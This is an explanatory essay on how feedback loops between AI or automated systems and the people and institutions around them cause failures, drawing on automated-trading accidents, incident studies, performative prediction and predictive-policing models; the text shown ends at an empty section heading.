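# Socio-technical feedback loops as a source of AI failures

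## What is a socio-technical feedback loop, and how does it differ from a bug?

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives around it. A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output changes its own later input, training data, reward or use. The loop is socio-technical when that chain passes through people or institutions. Suppose a police department sends patrols where software predicts crime. The patrols make arrests, which enter the records the software uses for its next predictions. The predictions can drift away from the places where most crime happens even if the code has no bugs.

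These loops are hard to handle by testing and repairing the program, because much of the loop lies outside it. Two of the best-documented accidents in automated trading offer a clear comparison, because they happened in US markets within about two years of each other and had quite different causes.

### Two accidents in automated trading

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the sequence in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. An old routine in the router, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and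 stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere in the code and did not retest the routine.

In July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that switch set, the eighth server started the old routine and kept sending child orders because it no longer tracked how much it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

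Knight's software had a code flaw, or bug. A bug is a mistake that makes software depart from its specification, the statement of what a program or component is supposed to do. The router was supposed to fill orders and stop.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was not mainly caused by such a flaw. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of US shares dropped 573 points in five minutes, to 9.16% below the previous day's close, as Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate's banking committee. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their joint findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of the findings, describes how the crash unfolded.

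At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program whose only target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

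High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade rapidly and avoid holding large positions, probably bought the first contracts. They soon resold them, which raised the trading volume and therefore the selling program's quota. As a hypothetical example, if dealers pass contracts among themselves until a minute's volume rises from 10,000 to 30,000, the program's sales for the next minute rise from 900 to 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared. In the actual market, the price fell about 3% in four minutes. High-frequency firms then traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%.

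The selling program used trading volume as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the fund company's actual goal, which was to sell no faster than the market could absorb. Volume is a fair guide to what the market can absorb on a calm day, but on 6 May much of it came from machines reselling to one another, and some came from the program itself.

A reinforcing loop enlarges a deviation each time round. Engineers call this positive feedback, whether its effects are good or bad. A damping loop, or negative feedback, shrinks the deviation. Markets ordinarily have a strong damping loop because falling prices attract bargain hunters, but that afternoon prices moved too fast for enough of them to step in. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had another damping loop, an automatic safeguard that halted E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, even though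 the selling program kept selling until about 2:51. This is good evidence that the chain of reactions, more than the big sale alone, was driving the last part of the fall, although it is only one event and the pause also gave buyers time to return.

The loop did not start the decline. Worries about European debt had unsettled markets since the morning, and CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors with their own reasons to sell offloaded 30,000 more contracts, net, than investors with reasons to buy took on. The British trader Sarao also admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The case against him concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders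 by placing orders one intends to cancel.

None of this makes the crash a bug. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the transaction records of that day and the three days before it, and found that the high-frequency firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Their programs had not malfunctioned. They traded on 6 May as they did on other days, but in a market with fewer of the usual buyers.

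### How a system fails when its parts do not

Two writers on industrial safety had explained accidents of this sort in general terms. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), started from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and identified two properties of dangerous systems. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see in time. The other is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident, and extra safeguards may add further interactions. The E-Mini market was very tightly coupled in May 2010, when most of the fall took four and a half minutes.

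Perrow's accidents still begin with several things going wrong at once. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. One example in her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs gave off a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for their design. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its requirements said it should, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but nobody had specified what had to be true when the two worked together.

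Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system and a problem of control. A specification defines how a component should respond to the inputs its designers foresaw, but it cannot guarantee that other components or people will supply only those inputs. An investigator who looks for a broken part may therefore find none, and does better to ask which limit on the system's behaviour nobody was enforcing.

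Feedback loops are one of several kinds of harmful interaction. The lander's failure was also an interaction, but the signal travelled one way, from the legs to the engines, and the crash did not depend on any signal going back.

### Two tests

A failure involves a bug if the harm would not have occurred had all the code met its specification. It involves a feedback loop if cutting the path from output back to input would stop the harm from growing. A failure can involve both, only one, or neither.

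"Growing" needs some care here. A faulty machine that makes the same mistake a thousand times does a thousand times the damage, yet its error stays the same size. In a reinforcing loop the error itself gets larger, or more frequent, because of what earlier errors did. (The factor by which a deviation is multiplied in one trip round the loop is called the gain.)

By the first test, Knight's losses came from a bug, since a correct eighth server would have filled the 212 orders and stopped. Cutting the return path would not have helped, because that server was already running without one. The missing share count had been a damping loop inside the software, and the bug was its removal. The answers are reversed for the Flash Crash, which correct code did not prevent and which was followed by a recovery after the path was cut for five seconds.

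Other cases are less tidy.

**A badly chosen objective.** Starbucks used a scheduling program that fitted staff shifts to predicted customer traffic. Workers got constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. Hoffmann (2025) describes the case in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The program apparently did what Starbucks wanted, so the first test does not class the harm as a bug. But the harm didn't depend on a feedback loop either, because the shifts hurt workers directly, as much in the first week as in later ones. The fund company's selling program also had a bad objective, but its target, a share of volume, moved with the program's own output, and that dependence is the sign of a feedback loop. Some engineers would call any bad objective a bug in the specification.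 It is more helpful to reserve "bug" for code that departs from its specification, because a programmer who checks the Starbucks code against its specification will find nothing to repair.

**Deliberate misuse.** In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nude images, which circulated in messaging groups. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* to show how harm can reach children who never used the system. The app worked, and the images spread from phone to phone without feeding anything back into it. If their circulation had drawn more pupils to the app, that would have been a loop through demand, but showing this would require separate evidence. Misuse can also act on an existing loop, as Sarao's orders did.

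Suppose a company trains a model once, on a biased dataset that under-represents some group, and never updates it. The code may follow its specification exactly, but the model will make the same errors about that group for years. This is not a feedback loop, because the error stays constant even as it harms more people. It becomes one if the company retrains the model on records that the model's own decisions helped to produce.

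A bug can also start a feedback loop, as happened with Knight's second mistake. Its staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, so the human response to the malfunction made it worse. This still counts as a bug under the first test, because correct code would have prevented all of it. But the malfunction spread to the seven servers through the staff's actions, and a different rule for the staff would have stopped that spread. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

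The second test is often hard to carry out. Trading halts are unusual because they actually cut the return path, at a time recorded to the second. Elsewhere, the return path also carries information the system needs, so an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### What incident studies count

A socio-technical cause is not always a loop. Knight's organisational failings, for example, were all omissions. Before the market opened on 1 August, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. No second technician had checked the installation, and no written procedure required one to. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that its safeguards were inadequate, according to the SEC (2013).

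Chicago's gunfire detectors caused harm without any bug. The police department began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that reports suspected shots, in 2016. As Hoffmann recounts, an evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the following six years, twice as many as before. Officers then set out later for emergency calls from the public, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. The harm arose because the number of officers stayed fixed while the alerts took up more of their time.

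This matters for reading the statistics on AI incidents. Several studies report that most harm comes from use and deployment, but that alone doesn't show that feedback loops caused it. Three recent studies sorted reported incidents by cause.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public archives, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They could give one incident several causes. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from earlier work on more than 200 incidents, then checked them against a fresh random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database, again allowing several per case. Jiao and colleagues gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from an OECD monitor,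 and gave each exactly one primary cause.

| Study | Incidents | Causes per incident | Main counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI | Several allowed | Use 301; development and evaluation 118; design 112; release 9 |
| Hoffmann | 200, all kinds of AI | Several allowed | AI failures 89; harm by design or misuse, undetermined which, 48 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331, involving children | One only | Human, organisational and deployment failures 779; misuse 297; technical failures 196; privacy and data handling 59 |

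Of the use-related generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues found, 198 involved malicious use, largely deepfakes, and another 80 involved people using AI where others expected human work. These causes are socio-technical, but most of the incidents can be explained without a feedback loop.

The count of 779 organisational failures in the children's study is uncertain. The largest single cause in that group, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms", such as a Snapchat chatbot that discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Li and colleagues have a similarly named but more narrowly defined category, which they place under development. If the 398 incidents were likewise counted as technical, there would be 381 organisational failures and 594 technical ones. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about causes was 0.67, on a scale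 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional and claim only an association.

Assigning only one cause to each incident can also leave out contributing causes. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure, while noting that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police came. A scheme that allowed two causes would have counted the lack of required confirmation as well.

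More importantly for this question, none of the three studies sorts incidents by whether a feedback loop was involved. The closest category is Hoffmann's "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but causes harm because of where someone has deployed it. Hoffmann's Starbucks and ShotSpotter examples don't require a loop, but the Amazon example does involve one. An audit found that users who interacted with products promoting vaccine misinformation became more likely to see such products in their recommendations. The archives would miss most loops anyway, because they record single events, usually ones that reached the press. Both Li and colleagues and Hoffmann warn that harms that build up slowly rarely appear there. The studies therefore give good reason to look beyond the code for causes, but they don't show how often the cause is a loop, and a low count of slow harms in these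 archives is not evidence that such harms are rare.

### The objection that the products simply do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that debate about AI policy tends to assume a deployed system can do its job and to focus on whether the job is fair or wise, when often the system cannot do the job. They used reported incidents (283 of them, according to Li and colleagues) to catalogue these failures, which include tasks that no software could perform, ordinary engineering mistakes, breakdowns in use and false claims by vendors. Their argument challenges much socio-technical analysis, including accounts of feedback loops, because an elaborate social explanation may hide the fact that a product was defective and somebody should have withdrawn it.

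The most common mechanism in Hoffmann's sample was AI failure, which accounted for 89 of the 200 incidents, though that category includes biased output as well as malfunction. In one of her cases, Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received, and many lost hours although their condition had not changed. Scrutiny in court found errors in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, with wrong results for more than 19% of beneficiaries. These errors were bugs, though the case could be mistaken for one of bureaucratic indifference. The first test is meant to rule out bugs before anyone attributes a failure to a feedback loop.

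The objection is weaker for the Flash Crash. The fund company's selling program sold at 9% of volume, as specified, so in that sense it worked and the objection does not apply. One could reasonably reply that a program selling into a collapse it caused does not work in any sense its owner would care about. But that definition is so broad that every harmful loop counts as a defective product, and an engineer still has to find out why a program that passed its tests did damage in the market.

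Even in Arkansas, the bug explains only why people were assigned the wrong number of care hours. Complaints should act as a damping loop by alerting those who can correct an error. People did complain, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by a method that could not reliably produce correct ones, raises the same problem on a national scale. A defective product explains the first wrong decision, but not why thousands more followed the first complaint.

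## When does a small error grow, and when does it settle?

The selling loop in the Flash Crash escalated within minutes, but many feedback loops settle without anyone stopping them. Whether a loop escalates or settles depends mainly on its gain, the factor that multiplies a deviation on each pass through the loop.

### The arithmetic of gain

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will default on a loan, and retrains it every year on its latest records. The model overestimates the risk for self-employed people. Each year a fault in the data adds a fresh error, b, and the bank's own decisions send some multiple, g, of the present error back into the records. The simplest loop of this kind follows one rule:

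next error = g × present error + b

If the error starts at zero and b is 1 percentage point, the overestimate develops like this:

| Gain (g) | After 2 years | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 | Settles at 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | Grows by 1 a year |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | Grows ever faster |

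When the gain g is between 0 and 1, the error approaches b/(1 − g), where b is the new error added in each round. For example, if the gain is 0.9 and each round adds 1 point of new error, then 9 points of a 10-point error carry over to the next round, and the total stays at 10.

At that gain, a single 10-point mistake shrinks to 9 points, then 8.1, and eventually fades, so the loop is damping by the definitions used here. A damping loop can still do a lot of damage. New mistakes keep arriving before the old ones have faded, and they leave the bank ten times as far off as it would be without the loop.

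The early years also don't reliably show how large the error will become. After two years, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce errors of 1.9 and 2.1 points, and a bank would struggle to tell that difference from ordinary variation. After 20 years, the error is below 9 points with a gain of 0.9 and above 57 points with a gain of 1.1.

### Delay and saturation

With a positive gain, delay mostly slows the loop. If the overestimate takes three years to return instead of one, a gain of 0.9 still leads to 10 points, but takes about three times as long.

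Delay is more dangerous in a loop that corrects errors. Suppose auditors measure the model's error and each year subtract 80% of the figure in their latest report. If the report is current, an error of 10 points falls to 2 and then to 0.4. If the report is two years old, they subtract 8 points three years running, which takes the error to 2, then −6, then −14. The model now underestimates the risk, and the auditors' late corrections push the error above +21 by the eighth year. The delay alone has turned a damping loop into a reinforcing one.

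How long people take to react varies widely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) contrasts drivers, who adjust to a navigation system's new routes within hours, with loan applicants, who may need years to work out how a new scoring model treats them.

Saturation means that a loop's response stops growing once the deviation is large enough. If at most 5 points of error can return in a year, even a gain of 1.1 leaves the bank's error at 6 points from the fifth year onwards. Nearly all real loops have such limits. A default rate cannot exceed 100%, and rival banks would pick up many of the good customers this bank turned away. At some point the bank would also stop lending to self-employed people altogether, and the error would then stop growing only because the whole group was shut out.

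*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that engineers use such limits to stabilise amplifiers. It also states that positive feedback, which it defines as a loop that amplifies the effect of its inputs, always makes a linear system unstable. That claim needs a qualification, because the bank's loop is linear, and at a gain of 0.9 it amplifies a steady error tenfold and still settles.

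One of their simulations stabilised with a bad outcome. It modelled an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one less interested than the other in a particular item. Users who were not recommended the item left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Over 10,000 steps, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89, and then its size held steady.

### Five ways for a decision to return

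The term g leaves out a lot of detail, because an error can come back by several routes. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five routes by what the decision alters, and they checked this classification against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions. All five can occur in lending.

| Loop | What the decision alters | How the bank's overestimate could return |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is sampled | Self-employed people expect a refusal and stop applying |
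| Individual | The person | A plumber who cannot borrow for a van earns less and becomes a worse risk |
| Feature | The person's recorded features | A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, while a refused applicant has no chance to earn one |
| Outcome | The outcome | A higher interest rate makes the loan harder to repay |
| ML model | The model's training data | The bank sees repayments only on loans it granted, so it never finds out which refused applicants would have paid |

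The right repair depends on the type of loop. In the individual loop, the bank's records correctly show that the plumber has become a worse credit risk, so better data would only confirm it. In the feature loop, a person's record can change even though the person hasn't. Pagan and colleagues give the example of an applicant who opens several credit lines to look more creditworthy but is no more able to repay.

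When several routes return error in the same year, their gains add up in the simple linear loop. Suppose 0.4 of the bank's error comes back through higher interest rates, 0.3 through lost earnings and 0.4 through missing repayment records. With any one of these routes alone, the error would settle quickly. Together they have a gain of 1.1, so the error keeps growing, which studying each route separately would not reveal. Closing only the missing-records route would lower the gain to 0.7, and the error would settle at 3.3 points.

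Some loops reduce bias. In another of the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, the two groups were equally interested in the item, but the platform's records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform updated its records as users responded to recommendations, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. This result depends on the researchers' assumption that the new responses measured interest accurately. The lending equivalent is a borrower with an unfairly low score who gets a loan anyway and whose score rises after repaying it.

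That correction requires the bank to grant the loan in the first place. The simulation of the training-data loop, in which the platform saw responses only to items it had recommended, shows how much this matters. The prediction error soon vanished for the group with more interest in the item. For the other group it lasted far longer, because the platform rarely made the recommendations that would have exposed its mistake. (The urn model of predictive policing, which the next section explains, has the same shortage of evidence at its centre.)

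### Predictions that change what they predict

When the bank forecasts default and therefore charges a rate that causes it, the forecast is a performative prediction, meaning one that changes the outcome it predicts. Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter economic activity and so invalidate itself (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

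In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after it is published. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the outcome can be plotted against the forecast in a square. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. It may do so more than once, so several different forecasts could each come true if published.

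Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. In their framework, deploying a model changes the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. The developer fits a new model to the changed data and deploys it, the data change again, and the process repeats. It converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where the three terms mean the following:

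- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance one would have to shift the points, by the cheapest route, to turn one set into the other.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** is a minimum for how sharply the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit. When γ is large, the data leave little doubt about which model fits best.
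- **Smoothness (β)** limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.

Sensitivity (ε), smoothness (β) and strong convexity (γ) together limit the gain to at most εβ/γ. A one-unit change in the model moves the data by up to ε. That changes the slope of the loss by up to εβ, which moves the next best-fitting model by up to εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If the ratio is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but a particular system may still settle because its actual gain can be lower than this limit.

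The bank's interest rates show how this reduces to the first formula. Let the model be a single number, the predicted default rate for self-employed borrowers. Suppose 4% of them would default if the bank set its rates as though they carried no risk, and each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual rate by making the loans dearer. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean outcome, so retraining gives

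next prediction = 0.5 × present prediction + 4

This is the simple loop again, with a gain of 0.5 and the prediction in place of the error. A bank that starts by predicting 4% will next predict 6%, then 7%, then 7.5%, approaching 8%. The sensitivity is 0.5 because a one-point change in the prediction shifts the outcomes by half a point. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the convergence condition requires only a gain below 1, as in the table at the start.

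A model seldom influences all the data it learns from. Lee and Zrnic (2026) showed in *Partially Performative Prediction* that when the model does not influence a share α of the data, the ceiling on the gain is multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose a fifth of the bank's records were free of error and came from lenders whose decisions its model did not affect. A gain of 1.1 would fall to 0.88, and the overestimate would settle below 7 points instead of passing 57. A similar dilution matters for model collapse, where new models train on the output of older ones.

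Outside data, however, also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession, and retraining always lags behind. In Lee and Zrnic's analysis, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far these outside changes move the stable model over time.

### A stable model can be a bad one

The bank's model is performatively stable at 8%. It predicts that 8% of self-employed borrowers will default, 8% do, and retraining on the new records produces the same model. Anyone monitoring its accuracy would find nothing wrong. Yet half of those defaults happen only because the bank charges higher interest to cover the defaults it predicts. If it set rates as though 2% would default, its forecast would be less accurate, but only 5% would default. The bank would also collect less interest to cover its losses.

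A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because this data gives the developer no reason to change the model. Another model may still have a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. To find out whether another model would do better, the developer needs to know what data that model would produce, and deploying the current one does not reveal this.

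*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, the model is one number, θ, between −10 and 10. Deploying it makes every data point z equal to 0.8θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so the model converges to zero, as the condition guarantees. But substituting z = 0.8θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.3θ². A model that starts at 10 has a risk of −30, and every retraining raises the risk towards 0, the worst possible value. Each retraining still looks like an improvement to the developer, because it lowers the loss on the data available at the time.

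This example is artificial, and stable models are not usually so bad. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. The bound shrinks as the sensitivity falls, so when predictions barely move the data, a stable model is close to the best one, provided the loss does not change too sharply with small changes in the data. Their example requires a sensitivity above half of γ/β, which still leaves a wide range in which retraining reliably converges but may converge on a poor model.

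Even an optimal model may be bad for the people it makes predictions about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk, learning, which fits the model to the data as they are, and steering, which changes the data to reduce the model's loss. A bank that charged ruinous interest could predict default almost perfectly, because nearly all its borrowers would default. Stability and optimality account for borrowers' interests only if the loss function includes them.

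The same problem arises in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a synthesis of 84 works, describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction appears correct. Retraining the model on that death strengthens the prediction for similar patients. A hospital that checks only accuracy may therefore place the most trust in the model's predictions for the patients it harms most.

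The opposite can happen with models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. Staff give high-risk patients extra care, fewer of them return, and a retrained model may then rate such patients as low-risk. If the hospital withdraws the extra care as a result, these patients still face the original risk.

### Why the gain is hard to measure

All these results take the sensitivity as given, but in practice hardly anyone knows it. To measure it directly, a developer would have to deploy many different models and record how the population responded to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had built a dataset this way. Such a dataset would cover only the models tried. Building it could be very expensive, and might be unethical in areas such as lending. If the population reacts slowly, each measurement could also take years.

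Most researchers instead take an existing dataset and add an assumed rule for how people respond to the model. These experiments can test whether a retraining method works under that rule, but not how strongly people respond in a real bank or hospital. Fybish and Susnjak likewise found that many proposed methods had been tried only on theoretical models or synthetic data. The mathematics of performative prediction is therefore much better established than any claim about which side of the threshold a particular real system is on.

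A rough estimate of the gain is least useful when the gain is just below 1, where a small error can grow large before it settles. If the bank knows only that its gain is between 0.85 and 0.95, a steady error of 1 point could settle anywhere from 6.7 to 20 points. If the range were 0.45 to 0.55, the possible results would differ by only about 0.4 points.

The bank may not be able to tell from its ordinary records whether a loop exists. Suppose it predicts that 6% of self-employed borrowers will default, and 7% do. A gain of 0.5 and an underlying rate of 4% would produce that result, but so would a gain of zero and a recession that has raised the underlying rate to 7%. To tell these explanations apart, the bank would need comparable borrowers to whom it had assigned different risks and charged different rates. Its records contain few such comparisons, because a single model gives identical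 applicants identical predictions, and they contain no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

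## What happens when a system's decisions determine the data it learns from?

Police records have a gap like the one in the bank's loan records, because officers discover offences such as drug possession mostly where they patrol. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen or, in some versions, who will be involved.

Predictive policing is a standard example of a harmful AI feedback loop, in which forecasts direct patrols and patrols produce new records that feed later forecasts. But most of the evidence for this loop comes from mathematics and simulation, and the best-known field studies mostly measured something else.

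### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). One showed the drug arrests police recorded in 2010. The other showed estimates of where drug users lived, which Lum and Isaac made by combining a national health survey with a computer-generated population that matched the city's demographics. Arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly.

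Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor of such software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm, which is based on earthquake models, gives each square of a city grid a long-term crime rate and raises it after each recorded crime by an amount that fades with time. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run had no feedback because the algorithm's choices did not alter the records, so it showed only that a bias in the records passes through to the patrols.

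To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed in every targeted square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the rest then kept widening. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols raise recorded crime, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Critics replied that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that drug crime was useful because health surveys measure it independently of the police. She added that the loop can start without biased records, since the extra crimes police discover would make even a representative dataset unrepresentative.

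### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to a city with two areas, A and B, and one patrol a day. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, which stand for past crime records. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back.
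2. The patrol discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
3. If it discovers one, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates. If 60% of the balls are red, A gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls. The gain is exactly 1, so nothing pulls A's share back towards the correct 50%. Chance moves the share a lot at first, then less as the urn fills and each new ball changes the share less, until it settles at a random value.

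The starting data determine which long-run splits of patrols are likely. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, from no patrols in A to all patrols in A. With 60 red balls and 40 black, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. A department could patrol for decades and still be acting on the imbalance in its first records.

If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, a department that matched patrols to crime would send 10/21 of them, or 47.6%, to A. In the urn model, all patrols eventually go to B. If the urn starts evenly split, discoveries in A and B arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. Once patrols also follow that ratio, discoveries arrive at 10 × 10 to 11 × 11, or 100 to 121. The effect of B's higher crime rate keeps compounding in this way, and A's share falls towards zero.

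How fast this happens depends on how long the department keeps its records. In an urn that keeps every ball, B's total would have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of red to black halved. If the department based each year's patrols only on the previous year's discoveries, the ratio would halve in a little over seven years. The proof of runaway concerns the long run, and for two areas this similar, runaway may take too long to occur in any real police department.

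### Adding crimes that residents report

Victims of burglary usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents of A and B also report crimes at daily rates of 10% and 11%, wherever the patrol goes. Let *w* be the weight the department gives to a patrol's discovery, 1 − *w* the weight it gives to a report, and *x* the share of patrols that A receives. On an average day, the urn gains this much weight:

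- **Area A:** 0.10 × (1 − *w* + *wx*)
- **Area B:** 0.11 × (1 − *w* + *w*(1 − *x*)), which simplifies to 0.11 × (1 − *wx*)

The patrols settle when A's share of the new weight equals its share of the urn:

*x* = 0.10(1 − *w* + *wx*) / [0.10(1 − *w* + *wx*) + 0.11(1 − *wx*)]

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), this becomes *x*² − 22*x* + 10 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.464. Other weights give these results:

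| Weight on patrol discoveries | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% (reports only) | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% (discoveries only) | 0% |

Reports stop the runaway because they keep arriving from A however few patrols go there. At equal weights, A loses little more than one percentage point. At 90%, it loses about a fifth of the patrols it is due, and the loop is still damping, but only weakly. The type of crime therefore matters a great deal, because burglary records consist largely of reports, while drug records depend much more on where officers look.

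Victims' crime reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the actual crime rate. This error can occur without a feedback loop, and giving reports more weight would not remove it.

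### Correcting for how often police patrol an area

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction in which the department counts a smaller share of an area's discoveries the more often it patrols there. With two areas, it counts each discovery with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

Suppose A gets 20% of the patrols. Over 10,000 days, its 2,000 patrols discover about 200 crimes, and the department keeps 80% of them, or 160. B's 8,000 patrols discover 880 crimes, and the department keeps 20%, or 176. The ratio of 160 to 176 is 10 to 11, the true ratio of the crime rates. The same holds for any split of patrols, so A's share moves back to 47.6%. Reports need no such correction, as long as they are independent of patrols.

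To use the method, a department has to know where its officers went and which crimes they discovered themselves. It also has to keep sending some patrols to both areas, since no weighting can make up for an area with no observations. And a patrol must be equally likely to notice a given crime in either area. If officers watch more closely or make arrests more readily in an area the software has flagged, the corrected figures will still be too high there.

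### A simulation with real crime records

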